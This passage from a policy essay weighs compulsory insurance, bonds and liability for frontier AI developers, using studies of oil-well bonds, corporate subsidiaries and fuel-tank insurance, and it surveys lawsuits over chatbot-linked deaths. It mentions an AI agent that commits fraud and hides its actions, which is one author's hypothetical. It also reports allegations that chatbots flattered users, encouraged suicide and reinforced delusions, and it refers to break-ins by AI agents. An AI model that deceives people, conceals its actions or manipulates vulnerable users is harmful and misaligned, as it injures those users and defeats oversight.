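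Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its yearly licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Because producers could not choose their renewal month, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) could compare producers that renewed just before the rule began with those that renewed just after, and bonded producers with those that did not yet need a bond.

The share of producers leaving the industry rose by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points, from a normal rate of about 10 per cent. Most that left were tiny. Among the smallest fifth, 28 per cent left in the year the rule took effect, up from 17 per cent the year before, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at 7 per cent. The companies that left were also more likely to have poor environmental records. Little worthwhile oil production was lost, because other operators took over many of the better leases. Small producers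 that stayed cut output by about 5 per cent.

The environmental results were better still. Companies leaving the industry had been abandoning about 16 wells a month, and that number fell to about 3. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter, though the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports no meaningful change among large drillers. The number of blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) per active drilling rig fell by 69 per cent.

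The evidence on which producers left is stronger than the evidence on blowouts. The rule covered every producer within a year, so Boomhower mostly has to compare environmental outcomes in Texas before and after it. Using Louisiana as a comparison group reduces the estimated fall in blowouts to 51 per cent, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 97 per cent. The blowout records cover the whole state, so we cannot tell from them whether the companies under most pressure from the rule were the ones that improved. Boomhower also dates the improvement from the law's passage, nine months before anyone needed a bond under it, which makes sense only if producers changed their behaviour in advance. However, the other rules Texas adopted at the time were mainly procedural and seem unlikely to have prevented blowouts.

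### Subsidiaries after *Bestfoods*

The Texas law exposed companies to more of the cost of the harm they caused. The Supreme Court's *Bestfoods* decision did the opposite for some parent companies, by making it harder to hold them liable for a subsidiary's pollution. It changed the law only where federal appeals courts had been holding parents liable for controlling a subsidiary, or for merely having the power to control it. Other appeals courts already required proof that the parent had abused the corporate form, so parents there gained little new protection.

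*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared factories in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003, including factories with the same parent company. It used the reports that factories file with the Environmental Protection Agency on their toxic chemical releases. Where parent companies gained protection, their subsidiaries put 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years. For subsidiaries of listed companies, the increase was about 17 per cent.

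The factories became 15 to 17 per cent less likely to change their production processes in ways that reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. They did not produce more or hire more people. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, where a parent's protection from liability matters most.

The main concern is that something else happening in the affected regions at the same time caused the increase, especially as there were only eleven regions. Akey and Appel left out each region in turn and still found an increase. They also found no increase at factories without a parent company, which the decision should not have affected. A regional boom or a change in local attitudes would probably have increased pollution at those factories too. The exact percentage is less certain, because the companies reported their own pollution and nearly 85 per cent of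 the records show no pollution going into the ground. How a study treats those zeros can affect the size of the estimate. But the increase was similar when Akey and Appel looked only at factories that had been polluting the ground before the decision.

This study examines liability rather than insurance or bonds, but it supports the judgment-proof argument for both. It also shows the effect inside large corporate groups, whereas the Texas producers were mostly very small.

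### Two ways of paying for leaking fuel tanks

Federal rules issued in 1988 required the owners of underground fuel tanks, most of them petrol stations, to have at least $1 million available to clean up a leak and compensate neighbours. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana created state funds to help owners meet this requirement. Owners paid a small flat fee, typically $100 a year per tank in such programmes, and a fuel tax covered most of the cost. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its tax and kept its fund running, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance.

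Private insurers charged according to risk. One insurer's prices ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for an old single-walled one. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared how often sites leaked in the three states before and after Michigan's switch.

| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–1994 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
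|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from July 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61 per cent |
| Illinois (kept its state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46 per cent |
| Indiana (kept its state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49 per cent |

Michigan's leak rate fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did. Yin and colleagues calculate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. About half of the difference between the states came from sites that stayed open, where Michigan's owners took more of their old tanks out of service. The rest came from closures. Sites closed at about the same rate in both states, but Michigan's owners were quicker to close the ones most likely to leak.

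The estimate depends on what would have happened in Michigan without the switch. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve as all three states approached a 1998 federal deadline for upgrading old tanks. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 per 100 sites. On that assumption, private insurance would have prevented only about 0.9 leaks per 100 sites each year, or roughly 2,000 over the eight years. That effect is still substantial, but only one state switched, and some unrelated change in Michigan could explain part of it. Yin and colleagues wanted to see the result repeated in the nine other states that had since closed their funds.

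Private insurance might also have led owners to hide leaks to keep their premiums down. Hiding a leak was risky, because the fine was $11,000 a day and an inspection would probably find the leak when the owner replaced the tank or closed the site.

Both systems were supposed to ensure that money was available for cleanups, so financial assurance alone cannot explain Michigan's improvement. The change was that owners of dangerous tanks had to pay more. An AI compensation pool that charged developers by size, as in Friedman's sketch, would be more like the Illinois fund than Michigan's insurers.

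Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail*, also found that insurance reduced releases from tanks. They add that a regulator with few inspectors can check that a station has a policy much more easily than it can check how well the station manages its risks.

### When the guarantee fails

Coal mining shows that a financial requirement can provide very little money. A 1977 federal law requires coal companies to post bonds large enough for the government to restore the land if the companies do not. But the law also lets a financially strong company offer a self-bond, which is only its own promise to pay.

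Wyoming accepted self-bonds from Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the country's largest coal companies. All three filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016 as the coal market collapsed. Wyoming had $411 million in self-bonds from Alpha and about $486 million from Arch. During the bankruptcies it settled for priority claims of $61 million and $75 million, together about 15 per cent of what the two companies had promised. The public avoided most of the possible loss because the companies or their successors later replaced the self-bonds with outside guarantees. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, suggested that Congress consider ending self-bonding.

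Other coal bonds were too small. West Virginia capped them at $5,000 an acre, even where restoring the land cost far more, and relied on a state fund to pay the difference. A tax on each ton of coal mined financed the fund, so its income fell as the industry shrank, just when more companies were likely to fail.

The federal government made a similar mistake with oil and gas wells on public land by leaving the minimum bonds unchanged for more than 60 years. When it raised them, ProPublica reported that, by the government's own estimates, the money set aside would have paid to plug fewer than 1 in 100 wells. An operator can now cover all its federal wells in a state with a $500,000 bond unless the government asks for more, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026). At typical prices, that would plug between 3 and 25 wells. *Fueling Failure*, a review of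 large bankruptcies from 2018 to 2020 by the campaign group Public Citizen, found that the drilling companies had bought $281 million in bonds against environmental liabilities that they estimated at $1.6 billion.

Small bonds also make it worthwhile to sell a liability to someone who will never pay it. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, covers wells in four states, including Texas, from 1992 to 2023. Idle wells that had changed owners were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later, and wells that went to small companies were especially unlikely to be plugged. Small companies may be able to run old wells more cheaply, and NBER reports that wells sold to them are more likely to keep producing, which could explain some of the sales but not why idle wells go unplugged.

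Boomhower's results cover the years around the 2001 law, and Texas has still not solved its orphan well problem. By October 2025 it had 10,029 orphan wells, the most since 2006, according to *Texas’ Orphaned Well Count Reaches Highest Level in Nearly Two Decades* (plawiuk, 2025). The state was plugging about 1,300 a year, fewer than it was adding to the list.

### What carries over to frontier AI

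Four-fifths of the Texas producers had yearly revenue below about $1 million, while the heaviest duties in the state AI laws begin at $500 million. The harms also differed, because leaks and abandoned wells happened often, stayed mostly local and left evidence inspectors could measure. Some findings depend on these conditions more than others.

Akey and Appel's result probably transfers best to AI, because it concerns how corporate groups respond to liability, and the response was strongest among subsidiaries of listed companies. It is a reason to make parent companies liable for damages that an AI subsidiary cannot pay. But a developer that wanted to halve the risk of a catastrophe might not know how, whereas a factory manager knows how much waste the factory produces and has well-understood ways to reduce it.

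The departure of small producers is a much less reliable guide. It helped Texas because the companies with poor records were more likely to leave, and thousands of others remained. If compulsory cover forced out one of five frontier developers, it would be the one with the least money, and there is no comparable evidence that poorer laboratories are more dangerous. Its staff and customers would probably move to its rivals, and the risk might move with them, although the rivals would be better able to pay for any harm.

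Michigan's experience offers some encouragement that insurers can overcome a lack of loss history. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* grouped underground tanks with earthquakes as risks with ambiguous probabilities and uncertain losses. Tank insurance was scarce and expensive in the 1980s, yet by 1997 several companies were selling it at prices that reflected each tank's condition. Tank insurers had two advantages that an AI insurer would lack: engineers already knew that old steel corrodes, and claims arrived quickly. At Michigan's early leak rate, an insurer with 1,000 sites would have seen about 65 leaks a year. Five AI developers, each with the 0.2 per cent yearly risk assumed earlier, would produce one catastrophic claim a century on average, and their models would have changed radically long before then.

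Risk-based pricing may work sooner for break-ins by AI agents than for catastrophes. Pricing catastrophe risk would require a test result that predicts harm as reliably as a tank's age predicts leaks.

The failures carry over to AI most easily because they depend little on how often accidents happen. A fixed sum in an AI statute would probably go out of date faster than the bonds for federal wells did. Allowing a developer to guarantee itself would repeat Wyoming's mistake, since a company can qualify while it is rich and then fail before the public needs the money. This supports Trout's proposal to ban captive insurers, at least for laboratories whose value could vanish in a disaster. A developer might also transfer an old model to a thinly funded company, much as drillers sell old wells, unless the law kept the original developer liable.

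None of these studies shows a financial requirement preventing a rare catastrophe. The Texas blowouts come closest, but they were serious industrial accidents that happened fairly regularly, about once a month for every 120 active rigs before the law. Large tanker spills are rarer, and they declined after Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required shipowners to prove they could pay for a spill. But the act also required double hulls, so the decline cannot be credited to the financial rule alone. Nuclear power is no better a test, because every large commercial reactor in the United States is in the same scheme.

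Testing directly whether compulsory insurance reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe would take far too long to be useful. Suppose the five developers together have a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, and insurance cuts it to 0.5 per cent. The chance of having no catastrophe in 30 years would rise from 74 to 86 per cent. Thirty years without one would therefore be very weak evidence that the insurance had worked.

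## Is it fair to single out frontier AI companies?

Texas oil producers, petrol stations and coal companies all had to show in advance that they could pay for certain kinds of harm. Most businesses never have to. A law that put frontier developers in the same position would treat them differently from other software companies, so its supporters need a reason for the difference. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

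1. A frontier developer can cause losses far larger than it could pay for.
2. People outside the company cannot check how carefully it works.
3. Frontier developers are few and easy to identify.
4. Operators of nuclear plants, oil tankers and space launches are in a similar position, and they already have special financial duties.
5. The law should treat like cases alike.
6. Therefore, frontier developers should have special financial duties too.

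Opponents accept the fifth premise and often rely on it themselves. They dispute the first four.

### Four disputed premises

The first premise is also true of companies that have no such duties. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion, more than CrowdStrike's yearly revenue, yet nobody proposed a special insurance law for security software. Supporters answer that a frontier model could do far more damage than a bad update, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. That may be true, but it is a forecast rather than a recorded loss. The premise also fits some developers better than others, since Google could pay for a $20 billion disaster and a young laboratory probably could not.

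Every manufacturer knows more about its product than outsiders do, and anyone with access to an AI model can test it. But testing a released model shows little about how the company guards its secrets, vets its staff or uses models it has not released. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a developer that lets a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this.

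However, secrecy is a better argument for inspections than for insurance, because compulsory insurance solves the problem only if the insurer also gets the right to inspect.

Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. A rule for so few companies is easier to enforce, because a regulator has to check ten companies instead of ten thousand, but being easy to find is not a reason to owe more than others. Frontier developers may also become harder to find. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that developers used to get most of their progress from ever larger pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining on that scale takes so many chips and so much energy that governments could see who was doing it. As more of the progress comes from other methods, governments lose this way of identifying frontier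 developers.

The comparison with nuclear plants, tankers and launches has a different weakness, because all three industries received protection from liability along with their duties. The Price-Anderson Act caps what reactor operators owe. The Oil Pollution Act limits a shipowner's liability unless the owner was grossly negligent or broke a safety rule. For launches, the government may pay claims above the insured amount. An opponent can fairly argue that if AI companies are given similar duties, they should get similar caps. But Congress capped nuclear liability because private companies would not otherwise have built reactors. AI developers have raised enormous sums without a cap, so that reason does not apply to them.

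### Which cases are alike?

*The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (Lyons, 2025) argues against special rules on grounds of equal treatment. Lyons gives the example of a job applicant whom an employer rejects because of race. The applicant suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or a badly designed algorithm, so the same law should apply to all three. Lyons praises Utah, where a company cannot excuse a breach of consumer protection law by blaming its AI, but faces no extra liability for using it. If AI exposes a gap in the law, Lyons would close it for everyone.

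In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil uses the same principle to reach the opposite conclusion. People who blast rock or keep tigers are already strictly liable because they expose their neighbours to an unusual danger. If training a frontier model is equally dangerous, exempting developers from strict liability would be special treatment.

Lyons compares the harm people suffer, while Weil compares the risks companies create. American law uses both comparisons, for different purposes. Someone who loses a leg in a crash can claim for that injury whatever the lorry was carrying. But federal law requires a haulier to have $750,000 of liability cover for ordinary freight and $5 million for some hazardous chemicals, because a chemical spill can injure many more people. Lyons's example is therefore a good reason to give victims of AI the same damages as other victims, but it has little bearing on whether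 the company should have to prove it could pay those damages.

Lyons also trusts general law to adapt, and the federal court opinions described earlier suggest that judges are willing to apply it to AI. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, doubts that they will ask the most important question, which is whether it was reasonable to build such a powerful system at all when nobody fully knew how to control it. Weil expects courts to ask only whether the company used established safety methods. Similarly, when an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or the driver should have chosen a lighter car. Strict liability makes the company consider whether to build the system, since it pays for the harm even if it followed established safety methods.

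### Tools and their uses

Many opponents of developer liability think the law should target harmful uses of AI. A general-purpose model can write a novel, check a tax return or draft a fraudulent email, and its developer doesn't choose which. The fullest version of this view is *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* by a16z, which invests in AI start-ups and so has a stake in the issue. The guide recommends presuming that users are liable for what they prompt a model to produce, unless responsibility clearly lies with the developer, as when the developer designed the product to do wrong.

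The guide addresses the obvious reply that developers can prevent harm more easily than users because only developers can change the model. a16z accepts that they can, but says the changes would be too blunt. To stop the rare user who tricks a model into producing something illegal, a developer might make the model refuse whole categories of harmless requests, which would make the product worse for everyone else. This argument is reasonable for deliberate misuse, but it applies much less to the hospital break-in, where the logistics firm only wanted delivery data.

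Weil gives the example of an agent whose user tells it to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends fraudulent emails, steals identities and hides what it has done. A careful user could not prevent or discover this, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution the developer should have taken, in which case nobody pays. Rhode Island's SB 358, a bill Weil helped design, would make the developer liable when an agent does something that would be wrongful if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

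Rules on the use of AI can also burden more people than rules on its developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan examined Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill that would have required impact assessments and risk plans wherever AI might materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans and similar opportunities. The bill defined a decision so broadly that, in their view, a company might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

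Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that if criminals used one company's agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each fraud separately, while the developer might have no duty to make the next 10,000 harder. Ball still thinks punishment should remain the main way to control illegal uses. Punishing users is compatible with holding developers liable, since a fraudster can go to prison and the developer can still owe damages for leaving out an obvious safeguard.

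### Small companies and open models

Compulsory insurance costs a small company proportionately more than a large one. At the prices insurers mentioned to Trout, $2 billion of catastrophe cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. That is 24 to 40 per cent of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million, the threshold for the heaviest state duties. For OpenAI, with sales running at about $50 billion a year, it is less than half of 1 per cent. a16z warns that heavy legal risk could produce a "liability cartel" of companies rich enough to survive the lawsuits.

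A higher threshold would solve much of this problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, purely as an illustration, covering companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. The same premium would then add 12 to 20 per cent to the smallest covered company's research spending. That is still a lot, but most start-ups would not have to pay it.

Strict liability has less of this problem because it requires no paperwork or audits, and a company that causes no harm pays no damages. For the same reason, Weil thinks it spares small companies the difficulty of satisfying fifty different states, which David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, described in Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025). Compulsory insurance could still create that difficulty, because each state could require a different policy. If legislators want to make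 insurance compulsory, it would be better for Congress to set the requirement than the states.

Financial requirements are harder to apply to open-weight models. Their developers cannot monitor users or cut them off, so a rule that made developers pay for misuse would push them towards keeping the weights private. Sacks called voluntary safety standards a "Trojan horse" that could become compulsory and shut down open models, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants more American open models to compete with China's, according to Revell's *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (2026).

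Supporters of liability can reply that the same features that make open models useful also make their accidents harder to stop. Ball, who favours light regulation, thought in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risks, but that this could change with later models. If it does, the fact that developers can't recall a model will be a poor reason to excuse them from paying.

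### Rivals abroad

An American law might also slow American companies without making the world safer. Koonin (2026), of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, argues that a government can regulate the use of AI within its own country but cannot easily verify how its rivals are developing frontier models. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reports that Sacks put the American lead over China at only six to nine months and warned against an agency that would approve AI the way drugs are approved.

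That objection is stronger against an approval agency than against insurance. A $200 million premium is less than two days' worth of OpenAI's reported 2026 cash burn. But insurance is supposed to change what developers do, and if an insurer insisted on three more months of testing, the delay would burden its customer far more than the expense.

The rule could cover foreign companies too. Under the Oil Pollution Act, the owner or operator of a foreign tanker must prove that it could pay for a spill before the ship can use an American port. Congress could require similar proof from any company that sells access to a frontier model in the United States, wherever it is based. This would not work for downloadable weights, because users can get them without buying access from the developer. If American developers stopped publishing weights and their customers switched to Chinese models, victims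 in the United States would find it harder to collect damages than they do now.

### The administration's position

These arguments became central to American politics in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the plan. Sacks, who had left the AI post but still advised the president on science and technology, replied that the companies were free to slow down without getting anything in return. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes him as saying they should stop pretending to need an approval process that "supersedes product liability". Josh Marshall, who wrote the article and is no admirer of Sacks, agreed that liability was a central issue, because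 technology companies have long left other people to bear the costs they create.

Bessent took the same position before a House committee. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026) reports him saying that the best guarantee of safety was for AI's creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". He also told the committee that the laboratories were asking for a liability exemption in exchange for slowing down. Amodei's proposed waiver concerned antitrust law, not liability for harm, although OpenAI had earlier supported the Illinois bill that would have limited liability for catastrophes.

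Neither official rejects every new rule. 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), citing a Bloomberg interview, reports that Sacks would accept some transparency and audit standards if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. Eastland reports that the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House group, told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences. Since general law may not require such disclosure, the administration is already treating AI companies as a special case.

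Critics replied that liability and regulation are not alternatives. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, points out in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026) that commercial aviation has both and would not be safe without them. He had made a similar argument to the Senate in 2023. When Hawley asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue, Marcus answered that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that old laws leave gaps. Marcus also quotes Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, who would require of AI everything the country expects of carmakers, airlines, drug companies and banks: government standards, verification, incident reporting and liability.

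Zephyr Teachout has more in common with Bessent and Sacks. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Teachout opposes the antitrust waiver, a separate AI regulator and any federal override of state law, all of which would free the companies from ordinary rules. But Teachout wants those rules to be much stronger, with further safety laws and more rights for private citizens to sue. Teachout argues that investors will not fund a product that carries high liability, so the company will not build it. Limited liability weakens this deterrent because investors can lose only what they put in, and they may think the possible profits are worth that risk.

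The administration's position has a similar weakness, since a court can hold a company liable for far more than it can pay. Compulsory insurance or a bond would cover more of that liability without dictating how the company builds its models or requiring anyone's approval. Someone who believes that liability is the best guarantee of safety therefore has a good reason to support financial assurance, even if they oppose most other AI regulation.

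According to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026), Bessent also told CNBC that the government could not take responsibility off companies whose own staff warned of extinction. That is a fair reason to refuse an exemption, but liability is not a safeguard against extinction, because no court could collect damages afterward.

### Protection is special treatment too

A law that shields AI developers from ordinary claims departs from equal treatment just as much as one that adds to their duties. Some who ask for neutral rules also ask for shields. For example, a16z defends existing law and opposes special burdens, but its guide recommends that legislators consider caps on damages for AI claims and a deadline after which nobody can sue over an old product. It would also end joint and several liability in AI cases, so each defendant would pay only its own share.

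One model for these limits is the federal scheme for vaccine injuries, which restricts lawsuits against manufacturers but also taxes each dose to fund compensation that victims can claim without proving fault. Copying only the restriction would leave people injured by AI worse off than people injured by vaccines.

The White House has also proposed a shield. Its National Policy Framework of March 2026 recommends that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models, as Tran (2026) explains in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. Six months later, Bessent told Congress not to give the laboratories a blank cheque. The two statements are consistent if the shield covers only crimes by users and leaves developers liable for what their AI agents do on their own. Even this narrower shield would protect a developer that carelessly sold a powerful hacking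 tool to criminals, which ordinary negligence law might not.

Ball's framework would protect developers from claims over misuse by customers, but in return they would have to meet a higher standard of care, as certified by private bodies licensed by the government. Whether this exchange is fair to victims depends on how much misuse the higher standard prevents, because people who are still harmed would often be able to sue only a criminal who has no money.

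### Who would be covered

Any special duty needs a test for which companies it covers. The table applies four possible tests to a hypothetical large developer and three harder hypothetical cases. The first three tests resemble those in existing laws and bills, and the fourth is Ball and Ramakrishnan's.

| Company | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million | Over $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research |
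|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer releasing a small, capable model | Only if its larger models count | Only if its larger models count | Yes | Yes |
| Small firm that fine-tunes a frontier model | Only if the original training counts | Only if the original training counts | No | No |
| Supermarket chain with a weak chatbot | No | No | Yes | No |
| Start-up whose $20 million model matches last year's frontier | Probably not | No | No | No |

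The first two tests should apply to companies and not to single models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini were probably trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, although o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding. Computing power is also hard to count, because a law would have to specify whether to include failed training runs or the computing that one model uses to generate training data for another. Revenue and research spending are easier to check, and a company cannot avoid tests based on them by splitting its work among many small models.

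The supermarket chain is the simplest of the three hard cases. If the test considered only revenue, a chain that had trained a chatbot to suggest recipes would have to insure against biological weapons. California, New York and Illinois avoid this by testing for computing power as well as revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test also avoids it, because it counts only spending on models meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks.

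A firm that fine-tunes a model, training someone else's model further for its own purposes, is a harder case. Suppose the firm has $5 million and carelessly removes a safeguard, and the modified model causes $500 million in damage. Under Rhode Island's SB 358, the original developer would not be liable if the firm could have foreseen the harm, and victims could collect 1 per cent of their losses from the firm. Under the ARCH Act, the original developer would pay for the firm's mistake if the harm counted as catastrophic. SB 358's result is fairer to the developer, and the ARCH Act's is fairer to the victims. A developer that still hosts the model could require firms that fine-tune it to carry insurance, which would help both the developer and the victims, but it could not enforce that condition on someone who had downloaded the weights.

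None of the four tests reliably catches the start-up, and cases like it will become common. Ball expects any AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. If that holds for training, a model that costs $1 billion to match today will cost about $100 million to match next year and $10 million the year after. Meanwhile, a fixed computing threshold will catch more companies that are no longer near the frontier, because computing keeps getting cheaper.

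The first premise of the argument for special duties implies that the start-up should be covered, because its model is as capable as one whose developer needed insurance a year earlier, and the start-up has much less money. Ball gives a reason to treat it differently, which is that society is least prepared for abilities that have just appeared. This makes sense for hacking, since companies can use the year to repair the weaknesses that the first model could find. It makes much less sense for biological weapons, because people are no better protected against a new virus a year later unless somebody has used the time to prepare.

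Instead of using proxies, legislators could cover any model that tests show to be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, or not to disclose them. A government body could run the tests itself, but it would first have to identify any start-up whose model might be dangerous.

Even with a perfect test, requiring the $2 billion policy would effectively ban the start-up, because the policy would cost at least $120 million a year, six times what the start-up spent on training. Strict liability without compulsory insurance would let the start-up operate, but victims of a large disaster would recover almost nothing.

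## What harm AI has been shown to cause so far

A start-up that must insure against a catastrophe can fairly ask what harm models like its own have done. Opponents of special financial requirements say that AI has caused no mass deaths. People can easily stretch this into the claim that nobody has shown AI to have killed anyone, but whether that is true depends on what counts as AI and how much proof is needed.

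The evidence varies greatly in strength. An allegation is only what a claimant hopes to prove. A settlement shows that the defendant preferred paying to going to trial, perhaps only to avoid the cost and publicity. A company's admission is more convincing, because companies rarely invent facts that embarrass them, but they choose what to admit. Official investigators can demand evidence, and a jury reaches its verdict after hearing both sides.

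| Strength of proof | Deaths | Break-ins by AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation | Suits over suicides, killings and a medication death linked to ChatGPT | Iowa's claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents |
| Settlement | Suits against Character Technologies and Google | None known |
| Company admission | OpenAI did not tell the police about a future mass shooter's account (it does not admit causing the shooting) | Break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google |
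| Official finding | An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 | A British government institute reported an incident in its own testing |
| Verdict | A Tesla using Autopilot killed a bystander in 2019 | None known |

### Suicides linked to chatbots

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in October 2024, blaming a chatbot for the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide. He had been having sexualised conversations with the chatbot, which was based on a *Game of Thrones* character. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes the company's defences that the chatbot's words were protected speech, that product liability law does not cover a service or ideas, and that Garcia had identified no legal duty. None of these defences concerns what caused the death, and a court considering them assumes that the claimant's facts are true. The May 2025 ruling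 that let the case proceed therefore did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death.

In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and several others, brought by families in states including Colorado, Texas and New York. The filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The best-known case about a chatbot and a suicide therefore produced no finding on whether the chatbot caused the death.

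The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also argue that OpenAI could have blocked conversations about self-harm, as it blocks requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Its court filing, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), states that Raine told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the family quoted his chats selectively. The referrals could help either side, because they show that a safeguard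 was working but also that the conversations continued even though the software kept detecting danger.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide (Fortune, 2025). The claimants say OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree). The family of one of the dead, a 23-year-old graduate student, says ChatGPT encouraged him to ignore them. OpenAI said at the time that it was reviewing the filings.

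A California court has since put these cases and others like them before one judge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims among the early cases, over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Some of the claimants survived, so the number of suits is not the number of deaths.

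One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations about Stoic philosophy, and did not end the conversation or alert anyone when he raised suicide. OpenAI's general defence to the coordinated suits is that ChatGPT is a service, so product liability law does not apply to it. None of the suits had reached a verdict by the start of December. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that the litigation could last for years.

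### Users who killed other people

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia: two relatives at home, then five students and a teacher at a school. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account for gun violence eight months earlier. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, and the attacker opened another. Sam Altman later apologised for not alerting the police.

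Families of seven victims sued in April, and people who were at the school filed 30 more complaints in September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators wanted to alert the police and that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part in the decision.

In his apology, Altman admitted what OpenAI knew and failed to do, but this does not prove that ChatGPT made the attack more likely or that the police would have prevented it. The claim about the police may be easier to prove, since a court could examine what they already knew about the attacker and what they could have done in eight months.

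Two other cases are at an earlier stage. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside a state-court suit over his mother's death, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge decided only whether the two suits overlapped too much, not whether ChatGPT was to blame.

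In the other case, a widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

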